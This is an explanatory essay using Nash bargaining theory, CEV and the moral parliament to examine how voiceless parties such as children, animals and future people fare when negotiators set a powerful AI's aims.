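# Whether bargainers' care for others protects parties with no seat in a negotiated AI value target

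## Bargaining over an AI's aims when some of those affected have no seat

People who want different things from a powerful AI system could settle its aims by negotiating. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies which agreement the negotiators would reach, or which one would be fair to them. Most of this work concerns the negotiators themselves. But an AI strong enough to reshape a society would also affect children, animals and people not yet born, none of whom can negotiate or block a deal. Some negotiators will care about them, but it is not obvious how much that care would protect them.

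Suppose group A controls the chips an AI project needs and group B controls the trained staff. Neither can launch the AI alone, so they have to agree on what it will be for, and each sends one negotiator. Four others will live with the result: a four-year-old whose parents belong to A, the pet dog of a family in B, a hen on an egg farm, and a person who will be born in 2150. A and B are the bargainers, because the deal needs their agreement. The other four are voiceless parties, meaning that the deal affects them but they can neither negotiate nor withhold agreement. The bargaining groups include people devoted to the child, a few who care about the dog, and perhaps some who sympathise with the hen, though many like cheap eggs. None of these people will ever meet the person born in 2150.

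### The Nash solution

The best-known account of what two bargainers should agree on comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from the outcome in which the two do not cooperate at all. Economists now call this the disagreement point: what each party gets if talks fail. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes it as each person falling back on her outside option. A bargainer's gain is the difference between what the deal gives her and what she would have had there. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains,

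$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B),$$

where $u_A$ is A's utility, a number that measures how strongly A prefers an outcome, and $d_A$ is A's utility at the disagreement point. Each further bargainer adds one more factor.

Nash derived the product from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, proving that no other solution meets them all. Baumann (2022) lists four conditions in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. Efficiency (or Pareto optimality) means that the bargainers do not settle on one outcome when another would make someone better off and no one worse off. Symmetry means that bargainers in interchangeable situations gain equally. Scale invariance means that multiplying all of one bargainer's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the chosen outcome. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the bargainers did not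 choose does not change the chosen outcome either.

The proof starts with the feasible outcome whose utilities have the largest product. Scale invariance allows both utilities to be rescaled so that this outcome sits at (1, 1). No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such an outcome and (1, 1) could push the product above 1. A large square, symmetric between the two bargainers, therefore encloses all the feasible outcomes and has (1, 1) on its edge. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require the choice of (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing the unavailable points does not change that choice.

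That last condition has attracted the most criticism. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) recounts one complaint, that the compromise should be able to move against a bargainer when most of the options removed are ones that favoured her. The best-known rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, drops the condition and sets each bargainer's gain in proportion to the most she could have gained. Parties with no seat have no better standing under it, since it also takes only the bargainers' gains as inputs.

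Because the bargain is scale invariant, an animal lover in A cannot get more for the hen by reporting all her own utilities ten times as high. The outcome depends on how much of her share she would give up to improve the hen's life.

Suppose A and B divide one unit of computing power, with $x$ going to A and $1-x$ to B. Each values a share in proportion to its size, and both get nothing if talks fail. The product of their gains is then $x(1-x)$. A 60–40 split gives 0.24, and the product peaks at 0.25 when each takes half. If A could instead secure 0.2 without a deal, the product becomes $(x-0.2)(1-x)$, which peaks at $x=0.6$. A then gets 0.2 plus half of the remaining 0.8.

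The result of a bargain depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail. In a negotiation over an AI, nobody can be sure what that would be. The groups might each build a weaker system, fight, or build nothing. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, distinguishes the outcome in which everyone simply pursues their own aims from the "threat point", where the players have chosen their fallback actions to strengthen their bargaining positions. Either may be bad for the players. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humanity and a far more capable AI, and emphasizes that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff. For a weak party, this can be less than it had before the two sides met, so a peaceful, efficient deal that both accept can still leave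 the weaker side worse off than if they had never met.

### Weight without a seat

In a sense the hen has a disagreement payoff too, since something will happen to her if talks fail, but it isn't part of the calculation. Each factor in the product represents someone whose refusal would stop the deal. A model that Treutlein describes shows where these factors come from. Players take turns making offers, which the others can accept or reject, and after each rejection there is some chance that talks collapse for good. As that chance approaches zero, the players' best strategies lead to the Nash solution. A player has a factor because she can keep rejecting offers until they improve, which neither a hen nor someone born in 2150 can do.

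Suppose A and B could set aside a share $h$ of the computing power for the hen's benefit, but neither cares about her. They would split the rest equally, so the product of their gains would be $((1-h)/2)^2$. This product falls from 0.25 when they set aside nothing to about 0.20 when they set aside a tenth. Since the bargain maximizes the product, the hen gets nothing.

That zero is not a finding about what she deserves, because Nash restricted his theory to cases in which neither individual can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A and B can transform the hen's life without her consent, so the theory does not cover her relation to them.

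A party with no seat may still get something, because nothing in the theory requires a bargainer's utility to be selfish. Nash required only that a bargainer rank outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, consistently. In his example, Mr Smith expects a Buick or perhaps a Cadillac, but Mr Smith could also prefer a future in which his dog has a garden. That would be an other-regarding preference, which is a preference about how someone else fares, whether kind or hostile.

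Mohseni's model contains a preference of this sort. The AI's payoff in it is $(1-\alpha)G + \alpha u_H$, where $G$ is what the AI achieves towards its own goal, $u_H$ is the humans' payoff, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI cares about them. When $\alpha$ is zero, the AI gives humans resources only as payment for what they supply. Above zero it has a second motive, since their payoff is now part of its own. Put a human bargainer in the AI's place and the hen in the humans' place, and $\alpha$ becomes a care weight: how much a bargainer values a voiceless party's share relative to her own. (The analogy flatters the hen a little. Mohseni's humans still have a factor of their own in the product.)

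Indirect weight is the influence a party with no seat has only because bargainers care about it. Direct weight is influence through the party's own term in the formula, whether or not any bargainer cares. Suppose the formula included a factor for the hen, so that A and B had to maximise the product of three shares, with zero as everyone's fallback. Each would get a third, even if A and B were wholly indifferent to her. Direct weight can also be smaller, because the Nash solution has an asymmetric version in which each factor carries an exponent. With exponents of 1 for A and B and 0.1 for the hen, her share is just under 5 percent. But the bargaining itself doesn't determine the 0.1, so someone has to choose it, presumably on moral grounds, and then get A and B to accept it. Indirect weight needs no such decision, and a model with two bargainers and one absent party can show how that party's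 share depends on how much the bargainers care.

Current work on AI alignment does not always distinguish these two kinds of influence. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach under ideal conditions. One way it formalises the ideal is as the Nash product over all "affected agents", which seems to give direct weight to everyone a decision affects. Yet it also describes a contract as something that "self-interested agents freely opt in to", which a hen cannot do. The paper also allows utility to mean either an agent's preferences or her welfare, and this choice matters a great deal for the child in the example. If A's factor measures preferences, it includes the parents' love for the child. If it measures welfare, the child counts in it only as far as the parents'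 own happiness depends on the child's, and needs a separate factor to count for more.

### Two proposals for AI

The problem of the missing parties predates this recent work. It arose over coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. The AI would model people's minds, estimate how their wishes would change with better information and longer reflection, and act where the results agree. It would consider how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about,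 though Yudkowsky treated these rules as provisional.

Any such procedure needs a list of whose wishes to start from, called the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's contains only existing humans. He would have the programmers begin with humanity's billions "as they exist today" and let those people decide, once extrapolated, whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and fuller statement of the proposal, uses the same base. It includes very young children and uncontacted tribes but excludes other mammals, people of the past and minds elsewhere in the universe. The base therefore includes the child in the example, but not the dog, the hen or the person born in 2150.

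The child's place in the base gives it direct weight that it did not earn through power, even though Yudkowsky's case for leaving animals out rests partly on their inability to object. Yudkowsky worried that an infant's wishes, extrapolated on their own, might not include becoming a human adult, since the parents are the ones who have that future in mind. An infant would therefore depend on other people's wishes even though its own were counted. Who belongs in the base is also open to dispute. A commenter on the Arbital page listed several alternatives, including every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, all humans who have ever lived, and the people of future generations, and doubted that any of them was the obvious one for everyone to agree on.

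A second proposal addresses how to compromise when wishes conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised it for a single person unsure which moral theory is right. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009) imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. They act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so a bare majority cannot ignore everyone else. A small faction can then give up influence on matters it cares less about to prevail on the one it cares about most. In Bostrom's example, a person who gives 90 percent probability to egoism and 10 percent to utilitarianism ends up living selfishly while donating part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

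The delegates in this parliament represent theories, so animals have only indirect weight. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) discusses a diner, Kira, choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40 percent credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30 percent to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to a flat ban on eating pork. No delegate represents the pig or the clam, but 60 percent of the delegates hold views that rule out the pie, and 10 percent hold the view that counts clams.

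Arbital carries the parliamentary model over to CEV, with people's extrapolated wishes in place of moral theories. Someone who wanted animals protected, against a majority that did not care, would have to spend some of her "negotiating strength" on it. At that point the hen's prospects depend on a bargain between other people, and on what one of them is willing to give up for her. Four positions are available on whether that is good enough:

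- The bargainers' own care suffices, because anyone who values the hen or the child can use her share of influence to protect them.
- Such care is insecure charity, because the voiceless receive only what others happen to want for them and have no claim if those wishes change or lose out.
- The bargain should include trustees, representatives with a seat or a weight in the formula whose task is to advance the interests of the voiceless.
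- Care for others should come out of the bargain altogether, so that each bargainer's factor reflects only how her own life goes.

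## How a bargainer's care becomes a share for someone absent

All four positions depend on how much indirect weight a given amount of care produces. We can calculate that weight by hand in a simple model, which also shows which assumptions matter. The model is only an illustration, and its care weights are made up.

A and B have one unit of computing power to divide, and they can set some of it aside for a voiceless party, C. Think of C as the hen. The three shares, $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$, add up to 1, and if talks fail everyone gets zero. Each bargainer's utility combines her own share with C's, using the care weight as an exponent:

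$$u_A = x_A^{1-a}\,x_C^{a}, \qquad u_B = x_B^{1-b}\,x_C^{b}.$$

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The care weight $a$ is the fraction of the unit that A would give to C if A controlled all of it and B did not exist. A would keep the rest. If A is selfish, $a=0$. In *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, Pollak (2022) uses the same form for married couples and likewise interprets the exponent as the share an altruistic spouse would hand over if she could dictate the outcome.

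Since both bargainers get zero without a deal, the product of their gains is just $u_A u_B$, or

$$x_A^{1-a}\,x_B^{1-b}\,x_C^{a+b}.$$

Suppose A and B add a sliver of computing power to one of the three shares. The logarithm of the product then rises at a rate equal to that share's exponent divided by its size. At the maximum all three rates have to be equal, because otherwise a transfer from the share with the lowest rate to the one with the highest would raise the product. So the shares are in proportion to the exponents, which add up to 2:

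$$x_A=\frac{1-a}{2}, \qquad x_B=\frac{1-b}{2}, \qquad x_C=\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

C has no factor of her own in the product, but her share appears there with an exponent of $a+b$ because A and B care about it. A trustee would add to that exponent. With $n$ bargainers the exponents add up to $n$, and C's share is the average of all their care weights. If one of ten bargainers gives her a weight of 0.5 and the other nine are selfish, she gets 0.05.

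Because of the multiplication, A's utility is zero if C gets nothing, even if A's care weight is tiny and she gets a great deal for herself. She would be no better off than if talks had failed. This is a strong assumption, since few people who feel mildly sorry for hens would regard a deal that ignored hens as worthless. C's share depends a good deal on this assumption.

### Who pays

Let $a=0.2$ and $b=0$, so that only A cares. A gets 0.4, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.1. If neither had cared, A and B would have got 0.5 each, so all of C's share comes from A. A's place in the negotiation therefore gets C no more than A would have donated after an equal split, since a fifth of her 0.5 is also 0.1.

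Some effects of a bargainer's care hold for bargaining in general, and others only for the Nash solution. Pollak complains that bargaining theory "ignores altruism and assumes that everyone is an egoist", and works out how altruism affects all cooperative bargaining solutions by asking only which deals are efficient. Suppose a wife would give her selfish husband 30 percent of their joint resources if she alone decided. Then no efficient deal gives him less than 30 percent, because both would prefer to raise his share to that level. Altruism therefore narrows the range of efficient deals, wherever the disagreement point lies.

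Pollak's spouses care about each other, but the method also works for an absent party. In the three-party model, every efficient deal has

$$x_C=\lambda a+(1-\lambda)b,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the deal favours A's wishes over B's. The Nash solution with equal bargaining power has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If both care weights are 0.2, C gets 0.2 from any efficient deal, however lopsided the power between A and B. If only A cares, C's share depends on A's strength. It is 0.15 when $\lambda$ is three quarters and 0.05 when it is one quarter. So the hen is fairly safe from power struggles between people who care about her equally, and badly exposed to them when her only friend at the table is weak.

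### Pooled care and separate gifts

Now let B care too, so that $a=b=0.2$. The bargain gives A and B 0.4 each and C 0.2. Suppose A and B had instead taken half the unit each and then decided separately how much to give C. With a care weight of 0.2, each wants to keep four times as much as C has. If C ends up with $G$, A and B keep $4G$ each. The three shares add up to 1, so $G$ is one ninth, or about 0.111.

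A alone would have given 0.1, so adding a second person who cares just as much raises C's share by only 0.011. Each gives less because the other is also giving. Both would prefer the bargain, which raises their utilities from about 0.337 to 0.348. C's share is what economists call a public good for A and B, because both value it no matter who provides it, and people tend to give too little to public goods when each decides alone.

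Heal (2021), in *Empathy and the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, gives a general formula for the shortfall. When people with total wealth $W$ contribute separately, the public good receives

$$\frac{W\theta}{\theta+\sigma}, \qquad \text{while the efficient amount is} \qquad \frac{W\theta}{1+\theta}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how much they value the public good relative to their own consumption. Each person gives some fraction of her total concern for people's utility to her own utility, and $\sigma$ is the sum of these fractions. If people are indifferent to one another, $\sigma$ is the number of people. A care weight of 0.2 corresponds to $\theta=0.25$, and with two people the formulas give 0.111 and 0.2, as before.

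Heal is interested in what happens when $\sigma$ falls. If A and B each gave a quarter of their concern to the other's utility, $\sigma$ would be 1.5 and C would get 0.143, because each would be giving partly for the other's sake. Separate gifts reach the efficient 0.2 only when A and B each care about the other's utility as much as their own, whereas bargaining reaches it even if they don't care about each other at all.

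| Who cares, and how much | C's share from separate gifts | C's share from the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.2, B 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| A 0.2, B 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| A 0.2, B 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| Ten bargainers, 0.2 each | 0.024 | 0.200 |

If B cares half as much as A, B gives nothing on her own, because A's gift of 0.1 already leaves C with more than B would have wanted to provide. The bargain has B give 0.05, which leaves her worse off than if she had kept her half and let A do the giving. She accepts because in the model she gets nothing without a deal. If each of them instead got half without a deal and could give freely, B could hold out for better terms.

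Even when A and B care equally, the result depends on each knowing how much the other cares. Suppose instead that A can claim any care weight she likes. If she claims $a'$, the formula leaves her with $(1-a')/2$, which is what she would have after giving $a'/2$ from her own half. Choosing what to claim is therefore the same problem as choosing what to give, and all the free-riding returns. When both have true weights of 0.2, each does best by claiming 0.111, and C gets 0.111.

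An AI that worked out people's wishes by modelling their minds, as Yudkowsky proposed for CEV, would not have to rely on what they said they wanted, but human negotiators mostly would. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) offers some encouragement on a related problem. It shows that when people pay voluntarily into a common pot, and the money goes to whichever mix of projects maximises the Nash product, they have an incentive to contribute.

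Another motive that might help is what Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) calls Kantian morality, which means giving some weight to how you would fare if the other side used your own strategy. The paper, *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studies buyers and sellers who know things the other side doesn't. Even quite altruistic traders can fail to make worthwhile trades, but when every trade is worth making, a slight degree of Kantian morality is enough to prevent this. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu (2024), in *Moral Preferences in Bargaining*, study people with this motive in one of Nash's bargaining games and also find outcomes that differ from those among altruists. In the three-party model, an A who asked only what would happen if B made the same claim would report her true 0.2. However, this literature is mostly about how bargainers treat each other and seldom about absent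 parties.

### The same care in a different formula

The rule that the carer gives up all of C's share depends on the form of her utility function. Suppose B is still selfish, but A's utility is $x_A x_C^{t}$. With $t=0.25$, A would still give C a fifth if she controlled the whole unit. The Nash product is now $x_A x_B x_C^{t}$, so A and B get $1/(2+t)$ each, or 0.444, and C gets $t/(2+t)$, or 0.111. Compared with an even split between A and B, B gives up half of C's share despite not caring about C.

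A's new utility is her old one raised to the power 1.25, so she ranks definite outcomes as before, but her attitude to risk has changed. Treutlein explains that two utility functions express the same preferences over gambles only if one is the other multiplied by a positive number, possibly with a constant added. Raising to a power doesn't fit that form. Suppose A is offered a coin flip that either doubles both her share and C's or leaves them both with nothing. With her original utility, she is indifferent between the flip and what she has. With the new one, she prefers the flip, and someone who is less afraid of ending up with nothing can drive a harder bargain.

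Nash allowed the parties to agree on lotteries, and when A likes risk this much, a coin flip for the entire unit has a higher Nash product than any definite split. If A wins the flip, she passes a fifth to C, so on average A gets 0.4, B 0.5 and C 0.1, and C's share again comes entirely from A's. But A and B can contribute equally to C's share without either of them liking risk. If A has her original utility and B is slightly averse to risk, with utility $x_B^{0.8}$, the exponents are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The bargain is then the definite split of 0.444, 0.444 and 0.111 again, and no lottery beats it. Whether a selfish bargainer gives up part of their share because the other cares about C depends on which of the two is more averse to the risk of talks failing.

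The Nash solution is scale invariant, so only the ratio of A's care to her self-interest matters, not how strongly she feels overall. If A felt everything ten times as strongly, including her own comforts, the hen would still get 0.1. If she felt ten times as strongly about the hen alone, the ratio would go from 0.2 : 0.8 to 2 : 0.8, her care weight would be about 0.71, and the hen's share would rise to about 0.36.

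Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object to models that put other people's utilities inside one's own, because their predictions can depend on a choice of numbers that nobody can observe. They prefer to define altruism by rankings alone, so that one person is more altruistic than another if the beneficiary would always prefer her choices. Both versions of A are equally altruistic under that definition, yet they produce different bargains. The objection is weaker here because choices between gambles do reveal attitudes to risk, but applying the Nash solution would require knowing those attitudes as well as how much people care.

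A more drastic change is to add the shares instead of multiplying them:

$$u_A=x_A+a\,x_C, \qquad u_B=x_B+b\,x_C.$$

Now $a$ is what a unit for C is worth to A compared with a unit for herself. (In Mohseni's version, the weights on oneself and the other add up to 1, so a weight of $\alpha$ on the other corresponds to $a=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.) If A and B start with half each and give a small amount $\varepsilon$ to C, together they lose $\varepsilon$ and gain $(a+b)\varepsilon$. Because their utilities start out equal, the product of those utilities rises only if $a+b$ is more than 1, and C gets nothing below that threshold.

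If A and B care equally about C, C's share jumps from nothing to everything as their weights pass 0.5. Two bargainers with weights of 0.49 keep the whole unit, while two with weights of 0.51 give it all to C. The change is less abrupt when the weights are unequal. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, A keeps nothing, B keeps 0.375 and C gets 0.625.

Neither formula is very plausible at the extremes. The first resources spent on a hen probably help her far more than the last, which counts against the linear formula. Someone who cares about her only a little can surely accept a deal that leaves her out, which counts against the multiplicative one. For the mild concern that most people seem to have, whether the hen gets a small share or none depends on which formula is used.

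### Refusing to give and voting to give

Additive utilities show why someone might refuse to give alone but support a levy on everyone, which multiplication obscures. Suppose A's weight is 0.1. She won't give alone, because each unit she gives up is worth only 0.1 to her once C has it. But suppose 200 people like her vote on whether each should give one unit. A would lose one unit and C would gain 200, which are worth 20 to A, so she should vote for it. In general, with $n$ people, anyone whose weight lies between $1/n$ and 1 will refuse to give alone but support the levy. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967) calls the corresponding problem in saving for future generations the isolation paradox.

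People often see it as hypocrisy to support redistribution but not give voluntarily, especially when rich people ask for higher taxes. In *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021) tested whether the two preferences actually differ. They put 1,600 online participants into groups of 4 or 200, made half of each group rich (with 350 cents) and half poor (with 10), and asked everyone what they would do if rich. Participants could give up 80, 100 or 120 cents so that the poor players would share 100 cents between them. They could also vote on whether every rich player should pay that amount so that every poor player got 100 cents.

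In groups of 4, 33.4 percent of choices were in favour of giving, compared with 15.1 percent in groups of 200. Support for the collective transfer was nearly the same in both, at 50.9 percent in the small groups and 48.9 percent in the large ones. A vote was far more likely to be decisive in a group with two rich players than in one with a hundred, so the similar support is evidence against the idea that people vote generously because a single vote rarely decides anything.

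The additive formula doesn't easily explain why support for the vote was about the same in small and large groups. For the same personal cost, a successful vote moved fifty times as much money in the large groups, so people who simply added up the benefits should have favoured it more there. The pattern looks more like the multiplicative model, in which C's share of a bargain stays at 0.2 however many people take part, while her share from separate gifts shrinks as the number grows. Wording also affected people's choices. When participants in the large groups could help one poor player, 34.4 percent of choices favoured giving to "a random one", compared with 48.7 percent for "your paired B player". Some of the reluctance to give alone may come from feeling like only one of many people in a large group.

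Similar evidence comes from a survey of more than 3,500 people about hypothetical social causes, reported in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* (Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk, 2019). Most wanted a mixture of private donations and government action, but by Lusk's account close to 20 percent would vote for a law and give nothing themselves. *Why Don't We Vote Like We Shop*, by Lusk, describes a case involving hens. In 2008, about 64 percent of California's voters chose to outlaw the caged eggs that Californians routinely bought. Lusk regards the cause as unsettled. Pooled concern is one explanation, but some voters may have expected the egg producers to bear the cost, and the voters were not necessarily the people buying the eggs.

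In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied the case of people not yet born, using a game in which successive groups could either exhaust a resource or leave something for the next group. When each player chose how much to take, the group almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because of a selfish minority. The researchers then had all five players vote on the amount and gave each of them the median vote. According to the Harvard Gazette (2014), almost every resource survived.

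These results don't transfer directly to a bargain. In the voting experiments a majority could overrule everyone else, which saved the resource in the resource game, but a Nash bargain gives the selfish minority a veto. If half the bargainers have a care weight of 0.2 and the rest have none, the multiplicative model gives C a share of 0.1, all of it taken from the carers' shares. The experiments support the idea that people will commit more through a joint decision than they will give alone, but a joint decision reached by bargaining would still need the agreement of the people who don't care.

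### Bargaining over a third person's share

The closest test of the three-party model is Schwaninger's (2021) *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, an experiment with the same structure. Pairs of students in Vienna divided 72 points between themselves and a third student who had no say. They could exchange numerical offers for up to two minutes but could not talk, and if they failed to agree, all three got nothing. The 96 bargainers played 20 rounds, changing partners as they went.

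Schwaninger also worked out the Nash solution for three kinds of bargainer, all of whom dislike inequality. If each compares her own share with the average and minds every extra point of difference equally, the third person gets a full third when both bargainers care enough and otherwise nothing. If larger gaps bother them disproportionately, the third person can also get amounts in between. Bargainers of the last kind compare themselves with each of the others separately and mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They always take equal shares, because a bargainer who gave the third person more than her partner did would fall behind her partner.

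That last version fitted best, accounting for 79 percent of the variation in what the third person received, against 69 percent for the version with disproportionate gaps and 10 percent for the simple comparison with the average. After the first five rounds, which let players learn the game, the third person got something in 65 percent of negotiations, and in 94 percent of those the bargainers kept equal amounts for themselves. None of the 720 opening offers in those later rounds had the proposer contributing more to the third person than her partner did. Of the 890 counteroffers that would have given the third person more, only 31 had the bargainer making the offer contribute more than her partner.

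So either the carer gives up half of what the third person gets, or the third person gets nothing. In the multiplicative model, she gives up all of it when only she cares. That model does better at predicting the average amount, since it implies that the third person should get the average of what each bargainer would have given if deciding alone. When Schwaninger's participants each divided 72 points alone between themselves and two others, they gave each recipient about 17 percent, and the pairs gave the third person about 15 percent. But few individual deals were close to that average. The third person got nothing in 35 percent of deals and exactly a third in 24 percent, and the same bargainer often gave nothing with one partner and a full third with the next.

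This can help or hurt the hen. A determined carer can sometimes get a less interested partner to contribute equally, which is more than a selfish B would give in the multiplicative model. In Schwaninger's best-fitting version, a bargainer whose aversion to being ahead is 0.45 leaves the third person with nothing when her partner's aversion is 0.7, but agrees to equal thirds when it is 0.9. If the partner refuses to contribute, the carer tends to give up on the third person rather than contribute alone. However, Schwaninger's third person was an anonymous fellow student, and the bargainers probably felt something closer to fairness than to love towards that student. A parent bargaining for her own child would hardly insist that a stranger match her contribution.

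## The view that the bargainers' own care is enough

Someone can hold that the bargainers' own care protects parties with no seat well enough, while admitting that bargainers who care usually have to give something up to protect them. In the three-party model, A gives up all or much of what the hen gets, but she would also have to give something up for anything else she wanted. She has a share of influence over the AI, and she can use it for hens, a garden or a longer life.

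The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a simple version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wants machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which they would have to learn from how people behave. Some of those preferences concern the welfare of others, so such a machine would already look after hens as far as people want it to. Russell accepts that the machine would exist to benefit humans and not, say, cockroaches.

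How much this helps the hen depends on how the machine combines different people's preferences. Russell writes a caring person's utility as her own well-being plus some fraction of the other's, much like the additive formula above, and he is sympathetic to adding up everyone's utilities. Suppose a thousand people each value a unit for the hen at 0.002 of a unit for themselves. Moving one unit from a person to the hen then subtracts 1 from the sum of utilities and adds 2, so the machine would keep moving units until the hen had everything. A Nash bargain among a thousand equal bargainers with these utilities has the same result. In the multiplicative model, by contrast, a thousand people with care weights of 0.002 leave the hen with 0.2 percent. Faint but widespread concern might therefore give her everything or almost nothing. Russell's argument is compatible with both, because he claims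 only that the machine would not discard whatever concern people have.

### Why not include mammals?

Yudkowsky had to address the question more directly because CEV's extrapolation base leaves out other mammals. On Arbital, he gives three replies to people who ask why.

Yudkowsky first considers that mammals may not matter morally in the way the question assumes. If they do matter, and almost all humans would come to see this after enough thought, then humanity's extrapolated wishes will include protecting them and perhaps giving their wishes a say. Including mammals from the start, however, could make a mistake permanent. He concludes that if extrapolated humans would not choose to include mammals, then including them wasn't right.

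Part of this is a prediction that animals will do well, which depends on whether reflection widens people's care. The conclusion about what is right rests instead on Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, in which "right", when a particular person uses the word, refers to what that person would want with full knowledge and reflection. On that theory, an animal lover whose extrapolated wishes included protecting hens could truthfully say that humanity's decision to ignore hens was wrong, even if most people's extrapolated wishes differed from hers. Yudkowsky accepts something similar elsewhere on the page, where he imagines a selfish majority and grants that its extrapolated wishes would not be a better moral guide from the minority's point of view. In any case, people's continued approval of cages after reflection would not make a caged hen better off.

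Yudkowsky also warns that even people who care about mammals' welfare might regret giving power to mammals' wishes. He imagines animals outvoting humans and choosing a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, later argued similarly that if spiders made up half of the extrapolation base, the future might contain a lot of prey wrapped in webs and dissolving from the inside. These are good reasons not to extrapolate animals' wishes, but they don't count against a factor in the formula that measures how well a hen's life goes, or against a human trustee who argues for her. Neither would require anyone to work out what a hen would want if she were wiser.

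The remaining reply is about fairness between people. Some humans may not care about animals even after extrapolation, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why the programmers should listen to an animal lover rather than to someone who doesn't care. He would have everyone negotiate, with those who care about animals using part of their influence to protect them. An animal lover might think it more just to build the protection in from the start, so she could keep her influence for other things. Yudkowsky answers that not everyone would agree, and that the programmers are trying to be fair and to avoid a fight over who rules the world.

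Yudkowsky regards this reply as particularly important, because the people who contribute to the AI project could use the other two to leave out the rest of humanity. They could say that they might be wrong to count other people's wishes, that their own extrapolated wishes would correct the omission if it was an error, and that other people's wishes might contain some horror. But other humans can support the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry about it, which blocks this move. Mammals, he notes, do none of these things. He reasons similarly about the dead. The living could decide to include the physicist Leo Szilard, but he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" if they don't.

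In the model, the dispute about fairness has little to do with the hen. When A has a care weight of 0.2 and B has none, A gets 0.4, B gets 0.5 and the hen gets 0.1. Suppose the programmers instead set aside 0.1 for the hen before the bargaining began, and A and B split the rest equally, getting 0.45 each. A and B really do disagree about which arrangement is fairer, but the hen gets 0.1 in both. What matters to her is the size of her share, and Yudkowsky's argument about fairness would be just as good if A's care weight were 0.01 and she got far less.

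### How much a determined minority can prevent

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a vegan or animal-rights activist doesn't need to seize control of CEV for it to protect animals. In a parliament like Bostrom's, a small group can spend most of its influence on the issue it cares about most. With a superintelligent AI around, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals, so Yudkowsky expects even a small group of strong opponents to be decisive. Mestroyer made a similar argument around 2013 in a comment on the LessWrong post *CEV: a utilitarian critique*. Mestroyer wrote that people who might value torturing others don't value it nearly as much as the victims would hate it, and that people who care about animals' feelings are probably numerous and strongly motivated.

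The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the bargainers' gains, can be used to test this. Suppose ten bargainers have settled their shares and only have to decide whether the AI should ban cruelty to hens. One of them wants the ban. It would reduce each of the other nine's gains by 1 percent, perhaps because they slightly prefer real eggs to the substitutes. Nine factors of 0.99 multiply to about 0.914, so the ban raises the product if it increases the tenth person's gain by more than about 9.5 percent. The required increase grows quickly if the ban reduces the others' gains by more or if a smaller share of the bargainers support it.

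| Share of bargainers who want the ban | Loss to each of the others | Increase in each supporter's gain needed for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 158% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 170% |

So the minority has a good chance of winning a ban on cruelty when the others have very little to lose, though this is not quite a veto. Each supporter of the ban could refuse the whole deal, but she would then lose everything else she gained from it, and the formula already reflects that loss. Someone who has devoted her life to animals may well value a ban at a tenth of everything she gets from the deal, but far fewer people would find that it more than doubled their gain.

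The outcome therefore depends on how little the others would lose. For eggs and meat, Yudkowsky's assumption seems reasonable, because an advanced AI could presumably make very good substitutes. It is less convincing for people who want the animals themselves, such as hunters, or farmers attached to a traditional way of life. In a 2025 LessWrong comment, Julian Bradshaw expected an AI built on general human values to trample the values of small minorities where they conflict with hunting, fishing and eating meat. Yudkowsky is probably right about the outcome if substitutes satisfy nearly everyone, but otherwise Bradshaw's prediction is probably the correct one.

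The argument also covers only cruelty that a ban could stop with little loss to other people. Giving the hen a long and pleasant life takes land or computing power that others want, so her friends have to give something up to get it. Another difficulty is that CEV, as Yudkowsky describes it, has the AI leave things alone where people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. His example is pizza toppings, which people should go on choosing for themselves. If an AI treated egg farming as another matter on which people differ, it would let the farming continue.

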